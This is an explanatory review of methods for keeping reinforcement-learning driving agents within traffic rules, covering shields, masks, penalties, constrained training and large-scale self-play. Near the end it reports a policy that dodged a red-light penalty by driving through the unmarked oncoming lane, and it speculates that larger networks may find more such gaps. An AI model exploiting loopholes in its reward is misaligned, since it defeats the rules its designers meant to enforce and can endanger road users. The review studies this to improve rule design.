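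In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield on probability intervals, with a risk budget for the whole drive. Suppose the remaining budget is 5%, and an action has at most a 10% chance of leading to a tight spot. Even the best driving from there needs a budget of 20%, but if the car doesn't end up there, no risk remains. The action uses 10% × 20% = 2% of risk, so the shield permits it. If the chance of the tight spot could be as high as 30%, the action would use 6%, which exceeds the budget. The agent may still choose it five times out of six and a risk-free action otherwise, which averages 5%.

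If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits keeps the risk of a violation within the budget, both during and after training. The engineer chooses the confidence level for all the intervals together. The more uncertain outcomes the model has, the wider each interval must be to reach that level. With 1,000 outcomes and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper limit after 100 successful attempts rises from 3.6% to about 10%, and getting it below 2% takes 525 successful attempts instead of 183.

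Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a *Pacman* game. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields based on observed rates earned high rewards but often missed the safety target when samples were few. The robust shields met the target wherever the program could build them, and their rewards rose as the intervals narrowed. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the target. Each safety figure averages three runs of only 15 test episodes each, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than the experiments.

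They also prove an upper bound on the return lost through caution. For discounted rewards, the bound contains the same factor 1/(1 − γ) as the calculation for over-strict rules, and the loss can shrink as the data improve.

A robust shield for driving would need a way to collect those samples without endangering anyone. The shield also assumes that the probabilities stay the same, but data from drivers in one city may be little help in predicting how often drivers make room in another.

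### Updating the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the agent gathers the data as it learns. The engineer lists what could follow each action, but doesn't supply the probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield. The shield permits actions that leave at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action meets that threshold, it permits the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

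At the start of training, nearly every action looks dangerous to a cautious shield because there is no data yet. The shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one the agent has hardly tried. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the evidence that would show the second is safe.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. On 5% of steps, it picks at random from all its actions. That helps it learn in a simulator, but a car that made ten decisions per second would take an unchecked random action every two seconds on average.

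The experiments covered five small problems, with every configuration repeated 100 times. In one problem, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping. After training, the unshielded policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, while the shielded one always took the safe road. In another problem, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The unshielded policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and earned an average reward of 30.35. The adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes to 3.9%, but the average reward fell to 8.27. A shield computed from the true probabilities was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes and earned 19.86. More than half of the lost reward was therefore due to the agent's incomplete knowledge of the probabilities, and the rest to the safety requirement.

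In the gravity problem, the shield's strictness also depends heavily on how far ahead the engineer sets it to look. A longer lookahead makes it stricter because the same 5% allowance has to cover more steps.

| Steps of lookahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A cautious shield does not always produce the safest policy. In a simulated task of avoiding another aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent finds a mediocre route early and uses it often, so the estimates for that route become precise. Safer routes that the agent has rarely tried still have wide intervals and look worse, so the shield keeps the agent on the route it knows. More optimistic shields, which use the best case within each interval,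 let the agent explore more.

### Learning when a rule applies

Sometimes the engineer knows the rule, but the car's software cannot determine whether it applies. The rule "Do not enter on red" is simple, but applying it requires a program to determine from a camera image whether the light is red.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to make this kind of judgement while the agent learns its task. They used puzzles, including sudoku with pictures of handwritten digits. The engineer writes the rules, such as not repeating a number in a row. The network estimates which digit is in each square, and the program combines the most likely reading with the rules to mask forbidden moves. The network learns without labelled digits, using only whether each move broke a rule. The fixed rules let it draw conclusions about related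 moves from a single mistake.

Across 16 puzzles, the masked agents broke the rules in 0.1% to 6.1% of training episodes. Ordinary PPO broke them in 14.9% to 100% of episodes, and in close to 100% on most puzzles. The masked agents broke the rules more often early in training, before the network had learned to identify what was on the board.

This method reduces violations but does not guarantee that none will occur. If the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the mask permits a move that the rules forbid. The network also has to learn from some violations, which are harmless in a puzzle. A car would have to learn to recognise red lights from recorded images or in a simulator before such a mask could protect it on the road.

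### A rule check on San Francisco streets

*SafetyNet*, from Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet, describes a rule check used in a real car in downtown San Francisco. The planner learned by imitating human drivers, so the paper doesn't cover training with rules, but it does show what a rule check can do for a learned planner in a busy city.

The check rejects a planned path if the car could not physically follow it, or if following it would mean running a red light or stop sign, violating another driver's right of way, leaving the road, or coming too close to where other road users will probably be. The program then generates alternatives, discards those that fail the same tests, and follows the remaining one most similar to the original plan.

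In simulations based on recorded city driving, collisions fell by 95% but still happened 4.6 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 220 miles. Uncomfortable braking fell from 312.8 to 24.2 cases per 1,000 miles, so the corrections did not make the ride rougher.

The simulation may overstate the number of remaining collisions because it counts passing within 5 centimetres of an obstacle as a collision and lets other road users change speed but not direction. Some collisions may also have occurred because the check relies on predictions of what other road users will probably do, rather than on everything they could do.

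The rise in overly passive driving, in which the car fell behind the recorded human driver and was much slower, may be partly due to the alternatives available when the check rejects the planner's proposal. The car can keep its speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead or make an emergency stop, and all three follow the lane. If the check rejects a way around a stopped lorry, the car can do little but wait behind it.

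## Putting the rules in the reward instead

If breaking a traffic rule is penalised rather than banned, the agent can break the rule when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty. A car can then cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, even if no engineer has written an exception for that case. But the agent makes the same trade-off with dangerous manoeuvres, so the number of crashes it accepts depends on how heavily they are penalised.

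### How many crashes a fixed penalty allows

The simplest design subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some engineers set the collision penalty by hand and others make it grow with the speed of impact. No safety standard defines safe driving in a way that would determine how large the penalty should be.

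*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) uses overtaking to show why the figure matters. Suppose a completed overtaking manoeuvre has a return of 1, staying behind the lorry has a return of −1, and a crash has a return of −r. If overtaking ends in a crash with probability p, its average return is (1 − p) − pr. It beats staying behind when

(1 − p) − pr > −1, or p < 2/(1 + r)

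With a crash penalty of 20, the best policy is to overtake even if 9% of attempts end in a crash. With a penalty of 1,000, it is still best to overtake when the risk of a crash is almost one in 500. More training doesn't help, because this policy earns the most reward. The penalty has to be about 2 million to rule out any risk above one in a million.

A penalty that large makes learning very difficult. The paper proves that the variance of the return grows with pr², which is 4 million here. Even after 4 million attempts, the estimated average return would typically be off by about 1, which is half the difference between overtaking successfully and staying behind. The agent would also need a million attempts on average to experience one crash. The paper therefore keeps hard safety constraints outside the learning process, in a conventional planner that chooses the car's path.

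Much smaller penalties can keep a car from moving, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, where the agent learned not to set off.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications. One test finds the crash risk at which a reward function scores a risky drive and a safe one equally, and compares it with a risk that people would accept. In the overtaking example, that crash risk is 2/(1 + r). Most of the reward functions failed this test and two others. At least 13 of the 19 also rewarded habits rather than outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

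### Limiting the average number of violations

In constrained training, the engineer sets a limit on violations instead of a penalty for each one. The agent receives a cost as well as a reward at every step, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If J(R) is the expected return and J(C) the expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J(R), subject to J(C) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The usual method combines the two in one objective, using a Lagrange multiplier λ that acts as an adjustable penalty:

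L = J(R) − λ (J(C) − d)

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy on this objective and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J(C) − d))

Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, λ is 2 and the step size α is 0.5. If the agent averaged 0.3 collisions in the last batch, λ rises to 2.1. If it averaged 0.05, λ falls to 1.975.

In PPO, the multiplier λ changes the advantage of each action. If a lane change has an advantage of 0.5 in reward and 0.3 in cost, its combined advantage is 0.5 − 0.3λ. This is 0.2 when λ = 1, so the update makes the lane change more likely, but −0.1 when λ = 2, so the update makes it less likely.

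The engineer no longer has to guess the penalty, but the limit applies only to an average. A limit of 0.01 collisions per drive allows an average of one crash per 100 drives, and those crashes can all happen in one situation. If 2% of drives include a merge in fog, an agent that crashes in half of those merges and nowhere else still meets the limit.

If the limit d is zero, J(C) − d can never be negative, so the multiplier λ never falls, and repeated crashes can push the penalty so high that the agent hardly drives. The multiplier also rises only after the agent has crashed, so it cannot prevent the first crashes.

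Hu, Chen and colleagues also object that limiting the expected cost leaves too high a chance of unsafe states, and they add a short-term constraint to the long-term one in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024). *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method with a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state, which could be high in fog and low on an empty road. This limits the expected cost from each state, but a crash can still happen.

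Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the costs from traffic rules written in temporal logic. As with a shield, a program turns each rule into an automaton, so the costs can depend on the order of events, as in "stop at a red light until it turns green". Unlike with a shield, a violation only adds a cost. The team trained several kinds of agent in CARLA for 100,000 steps each, with three random seeds.

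| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% |
| PPO with emergency overrides | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 1.0% |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 7.2% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 7.7% |
| Temporal-logic costs, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% |
| Temporal-logic costs, looser limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% |

The agents trained with temporal-logic costs performed best, but none of the agents drove well. The most successful completed less than a quarter of its route, and collision rates varied widely between seeds. Zhang and colleagues call the emergency overrides a mask, although the overrides replace a dangerous action with a fallback such as hard braking. Neither the overrides nor the shield reduced collisions, so the comparison is weak evidence about rule checks that work. Adding the costs increased PPO's training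 time by less than 1%.

### A ban and penalties on the same motorway

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) excludes banned actions from the Q-learning update as well as from the agent's choices. A small decision tree in the paper shows why restricting only the choices is not enough. One branch leads to a return of 3 through an unsafe state or a return of 1 by a safe path. The other leads safely to a return of 2. An ordinary agent takes the first branch to get the 3. If a check blocks the unsafe state only when the agent is about to enter it, the agent still takes the first branch but gets only 1. With the ban in the update, the agent learns that the first branch is worth only 1 and takes the second.

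They then added up to ten tempting but unsafe branches and compared the ban with a penalty of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The ban needed 25% fewer samples than the penalty with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. Both methods eventually rule out the unsafe states, but the penalty needs extra samples because the agent has to discover those states by trial and error.

The driving task was a simulated motorway in SUMO with 20 to 80 vehicles. The agent could keep its lane, change left or change right, while a separate controller handled speed and following distance. The reward was highest at the desired speed. Besides safe lane changes, there were two further rules:

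- Keep right: move right if both the current lane and the lane to the right are clear for at least 10 seconds of driving.
- Comfort: make no more than two lane changes in 10 seconds. The network learns to predict the number of lane changes that would follow each action, and the program bans actions for which the prediction is too high.

Kalweit and colleagues compared their method against penalties in the reward, penalties in the network's loss, and a check applied only when the agent acts. They tried 50 random sets of weights for each kind of penalty. All methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps of random driving, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

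Agents penalized for breaking rules either drove fast and broke them often, or drove slowly and broke few. Only the agent whose learning update excluded forbidden actions obeyed all the rules at every step, and it also drove close to the desired speed. The agent that applied the rules only when choosing actions did not change lanes in any of the ten runs.

Kalweit and colleagues describe the loss penalties as a Lagrangian method, but the weights stay fixed during training instead of adjusting to the number of violations. For a forbidden action with a learning target y, the loss is

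(y − Q)² + λQ²

which is smallest at Q = y/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a forbidden action worth 10 gets a value of 5, which still beats a permitted action worth 4. A properly updated multiplier might have done better.

The comparison also leaves out crashes. The safety rule was active for every agent, so none made an unsafe lane change, and they differed only in keeping right and comfort. Because the agents learned from recorded steps, the experiment cannot measure how often each method would crash while exploring.

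Kalweit and colleagues also trained their agent on about 20,000 steps from recorded German motorway traffic. In simulated traffic with 20 to 40 vehicles, it drove as well as the agent trained in simulation, but the two agents' performance differed more in denser traffic.

A more recent comparison, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), includes safety violations. Its shield estimates the safety of whole manoeuvres rather than single actions. In the LogiCity simulator, the shield led to considerably fewer violations than reward penalties or a Lagrangian method, and the agent still solved its tasks optimally. The shield has not yet been tested in a realistic driving simulator such as CARLA.

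### Ranking rules and allowing exceptions

Penalties have an advantage when two rules conflict. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues trained agents to pass an object blocking their lane by crossing a solid line, which German traffic law permits in some situations. They built 1,000 such scenarios in CARLA, each 80 metres long.

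Their rulebook is a ranked list of three rules. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying in the lane and staying on the road. Each rule normally has a weight of 1, but when the car approaches an obstacle, the weights of the two lower rules fall to 0.1.

The penalty for leaving the lane is proportional to the distance driven outside it. With a scaling factor of 1, driving 30 metres in the oncoming lane incurs a penalty of 30 normally and 3 near an obstacle. The car receives a reward of 60 for reaching the end of the route in its own lane, so passing is worthwhile either way. The lower penalty mainly makes the first attempts less discouraging, before the agent has learned that it can finish the route.

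The experiments fit this explanation. Agents that controlled steering and acceleration directly failed the task with or without the rulebook. When it chose among planned paths, an agent based on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, succeeded in most scenarios even with the normal penalties, and the rulebook improved its results further. Most of the remaining failures happened because the car returned to its lane too early, which a penalty per metre may encourage.

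A mask can include the same exception, but it can only permit or forbid an action, while a small penalty also encourages the agent to keep the detour short. But weights don't guarantee the ranking. If collisions also had a scaling factor of 1, the penalty for hitting something would be no larger than the penalty for driving ten metres in the oncoming lane. Bogdoll and colleagues also rely on the simulator to signal when an exception applies, so a real car would still have to recognise the blocked lane.

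People may also disagree about how to rank the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, adjusts its ranking to fit human judgements of example drives. It tries swapping the priorities of each pair of rule groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with those judgements, and repeats until no swap helps.

### Combining a rule check with a reward machine

Yan and colleagues use traffic rules both as a check and in the reward. Their reward machine is an automaton with four states, one for each combination of keeping or changing lanes and safe or unsafe distances to other cars. In the two safe states, the agent's reward is its speed divided by the desired speed, so driving at 8 m/s when the desired speed is 10 m/s gives a reward of 0.8. In the two unsafe states, the reward is zero.

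The check uses up to 11 deep Q-networks. The first chooses among speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lanes. If the safe-distance rules reject its choice, a second network, trained without that action, chooses among the other three. If the rules reject that choice too, a third network chooses between the remaining two.

The table compares this system with an unrestricted agent, a Lagrangian agent and a simple check that takes the highest-valued permitted action. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes without a collision, first in training and then in tests. The last row gives results for traffic in which other cars sometimes force their way into the agent's lane.

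| Task | Unrestricted | Lagrangian | Simple check | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0 / 8.6 | 89.5 / 96.9 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Joining | 0 / 97.3 | 84.6 / 57.1 | 99.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Leaving | 0 / 62.1 | 18.6 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 0 / 5.0 | 79.2 / 37.9 | 75.5 / 38.0 | 100 / 92.9 |

The Lagrangian agent crashed less during training than the unrestricted one, but it did worse in tests when joining and leaving the motorway. In ordinary traffic, the simple check was nearly as safe as the full system, but the full system was much better at leaving the motorway (80.2% success against 42.3%) and at handling forced lane changes.

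Yan and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and repeated the test with forced lane changes:

| Version | Training without collision | Training return | Tests without collision | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 144 | 92.9% | 155 |
| No reward machine | 98.3% | 164 | 87.1% | 70 |
| No additional networks | 74.3% | 25 | 38.8% | 26 |
| No mapping | 0% | −101 | 37.7% | −83 |

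Most of the safety comes from the check. Without the reward machine, the agent still avoided nearly all collisions in training and had a higher training return, but its test reward fell by more than half. The test reward somewhat favours the reward machine, because it counts keeping safe distances as well as speed.

The mapping adapts the rules to different road layouts and to cars that are between two lanes, and it determines whether the car completes or abandons a lane change. Removing it hurt test results as much as removing the additional networks did, and hurt training results more. The agent's car was limited to 10 m/s (36 km/h) in the tests, which is slow for a motorway.

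### Traffic rules as feedback for a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and text, and outputs driving commands. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) first trained such a model to imitate an automated driver in CARLA. They then improved it with rewards based on three parts of the UK Highway Code: adapting speed to conditions, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

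For each image, the driving model samples four possible commands and predicts where each would take the car a moment later. Another vision-language model describes the scene, for example a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross, and a logic program determines which rules apply. A command scores 1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each it breaks. Its reward is the average of these scores plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's command. Training favours commands whose reward is above the average of the four.

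The best version passed 97.6% of rule checks on about 3,600 test images, up from 92.9%. The largest improvement was in giving way, where the model never slowed down as required after imitation alone but always did after training with the rules. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%. Dagda and colleagues point out that the automated driver did not always obey the rules, so imitation could not have taught them fully. Following distance hardly improved, probably because it also depends on what the car in front does.

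They also retrained the model, leaving a different rule out of the reward each time. Giving-way violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the giving-way rule, to 5.4% without the speed rule, and to 4.4% without the distance rule. These figures suggest that learning to give way depended on all three rules, although they conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers.

After training, the model produces commands without a rule check, so no check can slow it down or fail, but nothing blocks a bad command either. The model never drove the car in these tests. It predicted commands for recorded images, and these were evaluated by the same rule program that supplied the rewards. On a road, an early mistake could put the car in a situation missing from the recordings, which could not happen in these tests.

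## Learning to drive from scratch in large-scale simulation

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues' car learned to follow its lane after about 300 metres of training on a real road, with a safety driver taking over whenever it went wrong. Nobody could train a car for city traffic this way, because it would make its early mistakes among other people. In simulation, a crash only requires a reset, and cars can gain experience much faster. The simulated cars in Gigaflow together cover 300 metres in less than a thousandth of a second. This makes preventing crashes and saving training steps, two of the main reasons for blocking actions during training, much less important.

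### Many copies of one driver

In self-play, the same policy drives every car, so at first the surrounding cars swerve and crash. As the policy improves, the surrounding cars drive better too, and each car faces harder situations without anyone writing them.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors (GPUs), with up to 150 road users in each world. Cars started at random places on variants of eight CARLA maps and had to reach random destinations.

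Each car gets its own random reward weights for the episode, so that the traffic includes different driving styles. Reaching a goal earns 1. The penalty for a collision is a random number between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed, and the penalty for crossing a stop line on red is a random number between 0 and 1. A car with a very low red-light penalty learns to run red lights when that gets it to its goal sooner. The network receives the car's own weights as an input, so one network can drive in many styles, and an engineer can select a cautious style after training. The network doesn't receive other cars' weights, so it has to be ready for reckless drivers.

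The program also makes some cars drive badly. Up to 5% sometimes fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The policy does not learn from these cars' steps, but the cars around them have to learn to avoid them.

A traffic-rule mask on every car would remove many of these hazards. For example, if no car could run a red light, none would learn to watch for others that do. An engineer could mask only some of the cars, but the shared network would then have to learn both restricted and unrestricted driving.

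### What more experience adds

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at different stages of training on a motorway where an obstruction forces several lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars from the far left sometimes managed to merge, and after 100 billion, all of them did so reliably. In a harder test, where three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, all the cars succeeded reliably only at the end of the full run, after a trillion steps and 1,900 GPU-hours.

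A much smaller training run is enough for a simpler task. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a network with about 50,000 parameters for 24 hours on one GPU. Each simulated car starts where a real car started in traffic recorded by Waymo, and has nine seconds to reach the place where that car ended up. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward does not depend on lanes, lights or signs.

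Cornelisse and colleagues built driving agents to serve as simulated traffic for testing other systems. In 10,000 unseen scenarios, 99.81% of cars reached their destinations, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The paper reports one billion steps of training experience in its results and two billion in a figure. Each scenario lasts nine seconds, so the collision rate is roughly one collision per car every half hour. That is far too high for a real road, but the leading imitation-based models for simulating traffic collided in 5% to 6% of scenarios.

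More training steps do not necessarily prepare a policy for unfamiliar drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes policies trained for 100 billion steps and tested both among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula. Longer training did not close the gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic. The paper recommends randomising reward weights, as Gigaflow does, to expose the policy to more varied driving.

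### Results in other simulators

Without further training, Gigaflow's policy beat the best earlier results on three sets of benchmarks, driving among unfamiliar drivers. Two of these, nuPlan and Waymax, use recorded traffic scenes from real cities, which the policy had never seen. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes | 93 | 90 |
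| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The earlier CARLA results come from a hand-designed driver that had the same exact information about its surroundings. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to drive well without blocked actions or human examples, at least when it receives accurate positions for everything around it.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that their policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. They compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for US drivers. But they measured the policy's average in the Gigaflow simulator, where every other driver was a copy of the same policy with cautious settings. For this test they also removed the random noise from the cars' movements, let the policy make 15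 decisions per second instead of about three, and made each vehicle appear 10 centimetres larger on every side.

The Waymax results are more relevant to a car that will share the road with strangers. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios of eight seconds each. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, either a simulated car did something the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into it, or the scenario began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. The scenarios total 98 hours, so the policy had about one at-fault collision per 20 hours of driving. That rate is based on only five collisions, and the scenes include many merges and difficult turns, but 20 hours is still far short of 17.5 years.

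*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) added unusual situations that Gigaflow's traffic lacked. Its simulator fills real road maps with construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers and scripted drivers. The resulting policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan. On InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult scenarios such as accident sites, it scored 70.9, while the best earlier planner scored 63.7. Wu and colleagues used the same network for both benchmarks but set its reward-weight inputs separately for each.

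A TerraZero policy trained only in US cities drove on the left in Singapore. Its realism score there was 0.747, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. The US-trained policy had apparently learned to follow lane direction rather than keep to the right.

These nuPlan scores do not show whether a policy stops at red lights, because nuPlan's scoring ignores red-light violations.

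### Which traffic rules emerged

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on the road in Tartu, Estonia. They trained a Transformer policy on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, then tested its behaviour on one traffic rule at a time in scenarios built on the same map.

| Rule | Reward or penalty in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | None directly | Obeyed in 127 of 128 scenarios |
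| Avoid other cars at junctions | Penalty for collisions | No collisions in 63 scenarios |
| Give way at a stop line | None | Car on the side road gave way in 41% |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | None | Stopped in 39% |
| Give way to a pedestrian on the crossing | None directly | Gave way in 85%, mostly by driving behind the pedestrian |

The policy learned rules that help it reach its destination or avoid a crash, but it did not learn who has priority. In each of the 63 junction scenarios, two cars would have collided if neither had changed speed. The car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scenario, so the cars evidently decided who went first in some other way, perhaps by position and speed. This works when both cars have the same policy, but a human driver on the main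 road expects the car on the side road to wait.

The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for crossing that line. The policy sometimes avoided the penalty by passing the light in the oncoming lane, which had no line. Sisask and colleagues found this in 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed in CARLA. In most of the rest, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator does not.

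Entering the oncoming lane can also be good driving. In one of Gigaflow's test scenarios, the policy briefly did so to escape an accelerating tailgater. A strict ban would have prevented both manoeuvres. The Tartu team suggests an additional penalty for being in the junction while the light is red, which would still allow the evasive manoeuvre.

The team left out a penalty for stop lines because its map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Without that penalty, the policy drove through stop signs in CARLA. In 62% of the 117 violations reviewed, it had nobody to give way to, and in 24% it gave way before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

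Violations like these, along with wrong turns, account for much of the gap between the two systems in CARLA. On one set of routes, the Tartu Transformer scored 17 and Gigaflow 99, although their collision rates in CARLA were broadly similar. On Waymax, where traffic rules affect the score less, the Tartu Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenarios and Gigaflow in 0.4%.

Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights in CARLA. The reason is unclear, since Sisask and colleagues believe they modelled lights in much the same way. Gigaflow's network was about ten times as large as theirs, and it had far more experience and had trained on CARLA's maps. Scale may therefore help, but a larger network could also get better at finding gaps in the penalties.

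Some rules are hard to turn into a penalty. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way for a program to judge whether a car gave way at a stop line. A mask would also need a definition of giving way, but it could use a cautious one, such as waiting whenever a car on the main road is within a certain distance.

Learning from human drivers is another option. *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. It rewards the policy for actions that are likely under a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data.

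### Driving from camera images

The policies described so far receive a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A real car has to work these out from its sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that plans directly from images. They trained it in a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres.

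Reinforcement learning from these images would take too long, mainly because each step requires running and updating a large network. Rowe and colleagues therefore first trained a small teacher network on object lists for 25 billion steps, using a version of Gigaflow's method. A larger student network then drove all the cars using images. At each point, the program copied the simulation, let the teacher drive on from there, and trained the student to plan the same path. Because the student was driving, it learned what to do after its own mistakes. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached a good score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than self-play reinforcement learning from images.

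To adapt the student to real cameras, they paired real images with simple drawings of the same scenes and retrained only the part of the network that processes images. In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings, the student completed 50.1% of its route on average and scored 38.5 overall. A network of the same design trained to imitate human drivers scored 35.7, or 38.1 with extra examples of recovering from mistakes.

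In the hardest HUGSIM scenarios, where other drivers try to cause collisions, the imitating network scored 32.5 and the self-play network 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitating network tended to drive fast enough to get away, whereas the self-play network gave way and got stuck. Across all scenarios, the self-play network's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the imitating network.

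The simple drawings leave out debris, weather and lighting, so the policy cannot learn to respond to them in training. TerraTransfer, a system described in *SHRED* (2026), instead connects a self-play policy to a pretrained image network.

### The expert knowledge that remains

All these agents start with random weights, but their designers still build in a good deal of knowledge about driving, mostly through the rewards. TerraZero penalizes collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic, and running red lights and stop signs. For a car, the penalty is 5 for violating a stop line and 3 plus a speed-dependent amount for running a red light. The random part of the collision penalty is at most 3, so at a given speed the penalty for a crash is never larger than the one for running a red light.

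Engineers also choose simulator settings that make the rules easier to learn. Gigaflow's red lights last at most 10 seconds, because discounting makes a reward worth less the longer an agent waits for it. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal just beyond the light and a penalty of 0.2 for running the light. With a discount factor of 0.999 and 0.3 seconds per step, waiting 10 seconds reduces the goal's value to 0.97, and waiting two minutes reduces it to 0.67. The agent would therefore get more reward by waiting at the short light but running the long one. Training only with short lights keeps it from learning to run long ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the trained policy also waited at the longer lights in the benchmarks.

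Training setups treat crashes differently. In the Tartu simulator, a collision ends the run for any car whose collision weight is at least half the maximum, so the car also loses all its future rewards. Cornelisse and colleagues let cars continue and collect further penalties. TerraZero can stop or remove the offending car.

The action sets contain knowledge about vehicles. Gigaflow's policy chooses among 12 combinations of forward and sideways jerk, and the simulator limits the resulting speed, acceleration and steering. These limits serve the same purpose as the kinematic mask in Hu and colleagues' merging experiment. Sisask and colleagues added a limit on tyre grip after their cars took bends at impossible speeds, and replaced some sharp steering angles with gentler ones because the cars could not keep straight.

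None of these limits depends on whether an action is legal or safe in the current traffic. TerraZero uses action masking only to give cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own controls, and driving the wrong way is "penalized but never masked".

A company that trains a planner without blocking any actions can still add a rule check after training, as Woven Planet did with its imitation-based planner. PlusAI (2026) describes a truck-driving system, SuperDrive, whose planner learns through self-play and proposes several paths. A separate safety layer called Guardrails checks the paths for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

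### Comparison with restricted agents

The self-play systems used vastly more experience than the restricted agents in the motorway experiments.

| Agent | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Restricted agent of De Cooman and colleagues | 200,000 |
| Restricted agent of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff | 1 million |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1–2 billion |
| Tartu Transformer | About 18 billion |
| Gigapixel's teacher | 25 billion |
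| Gigaflow | 1 trillion |

The Tartu figure follows from 57 years of driving at ten decisions per second.

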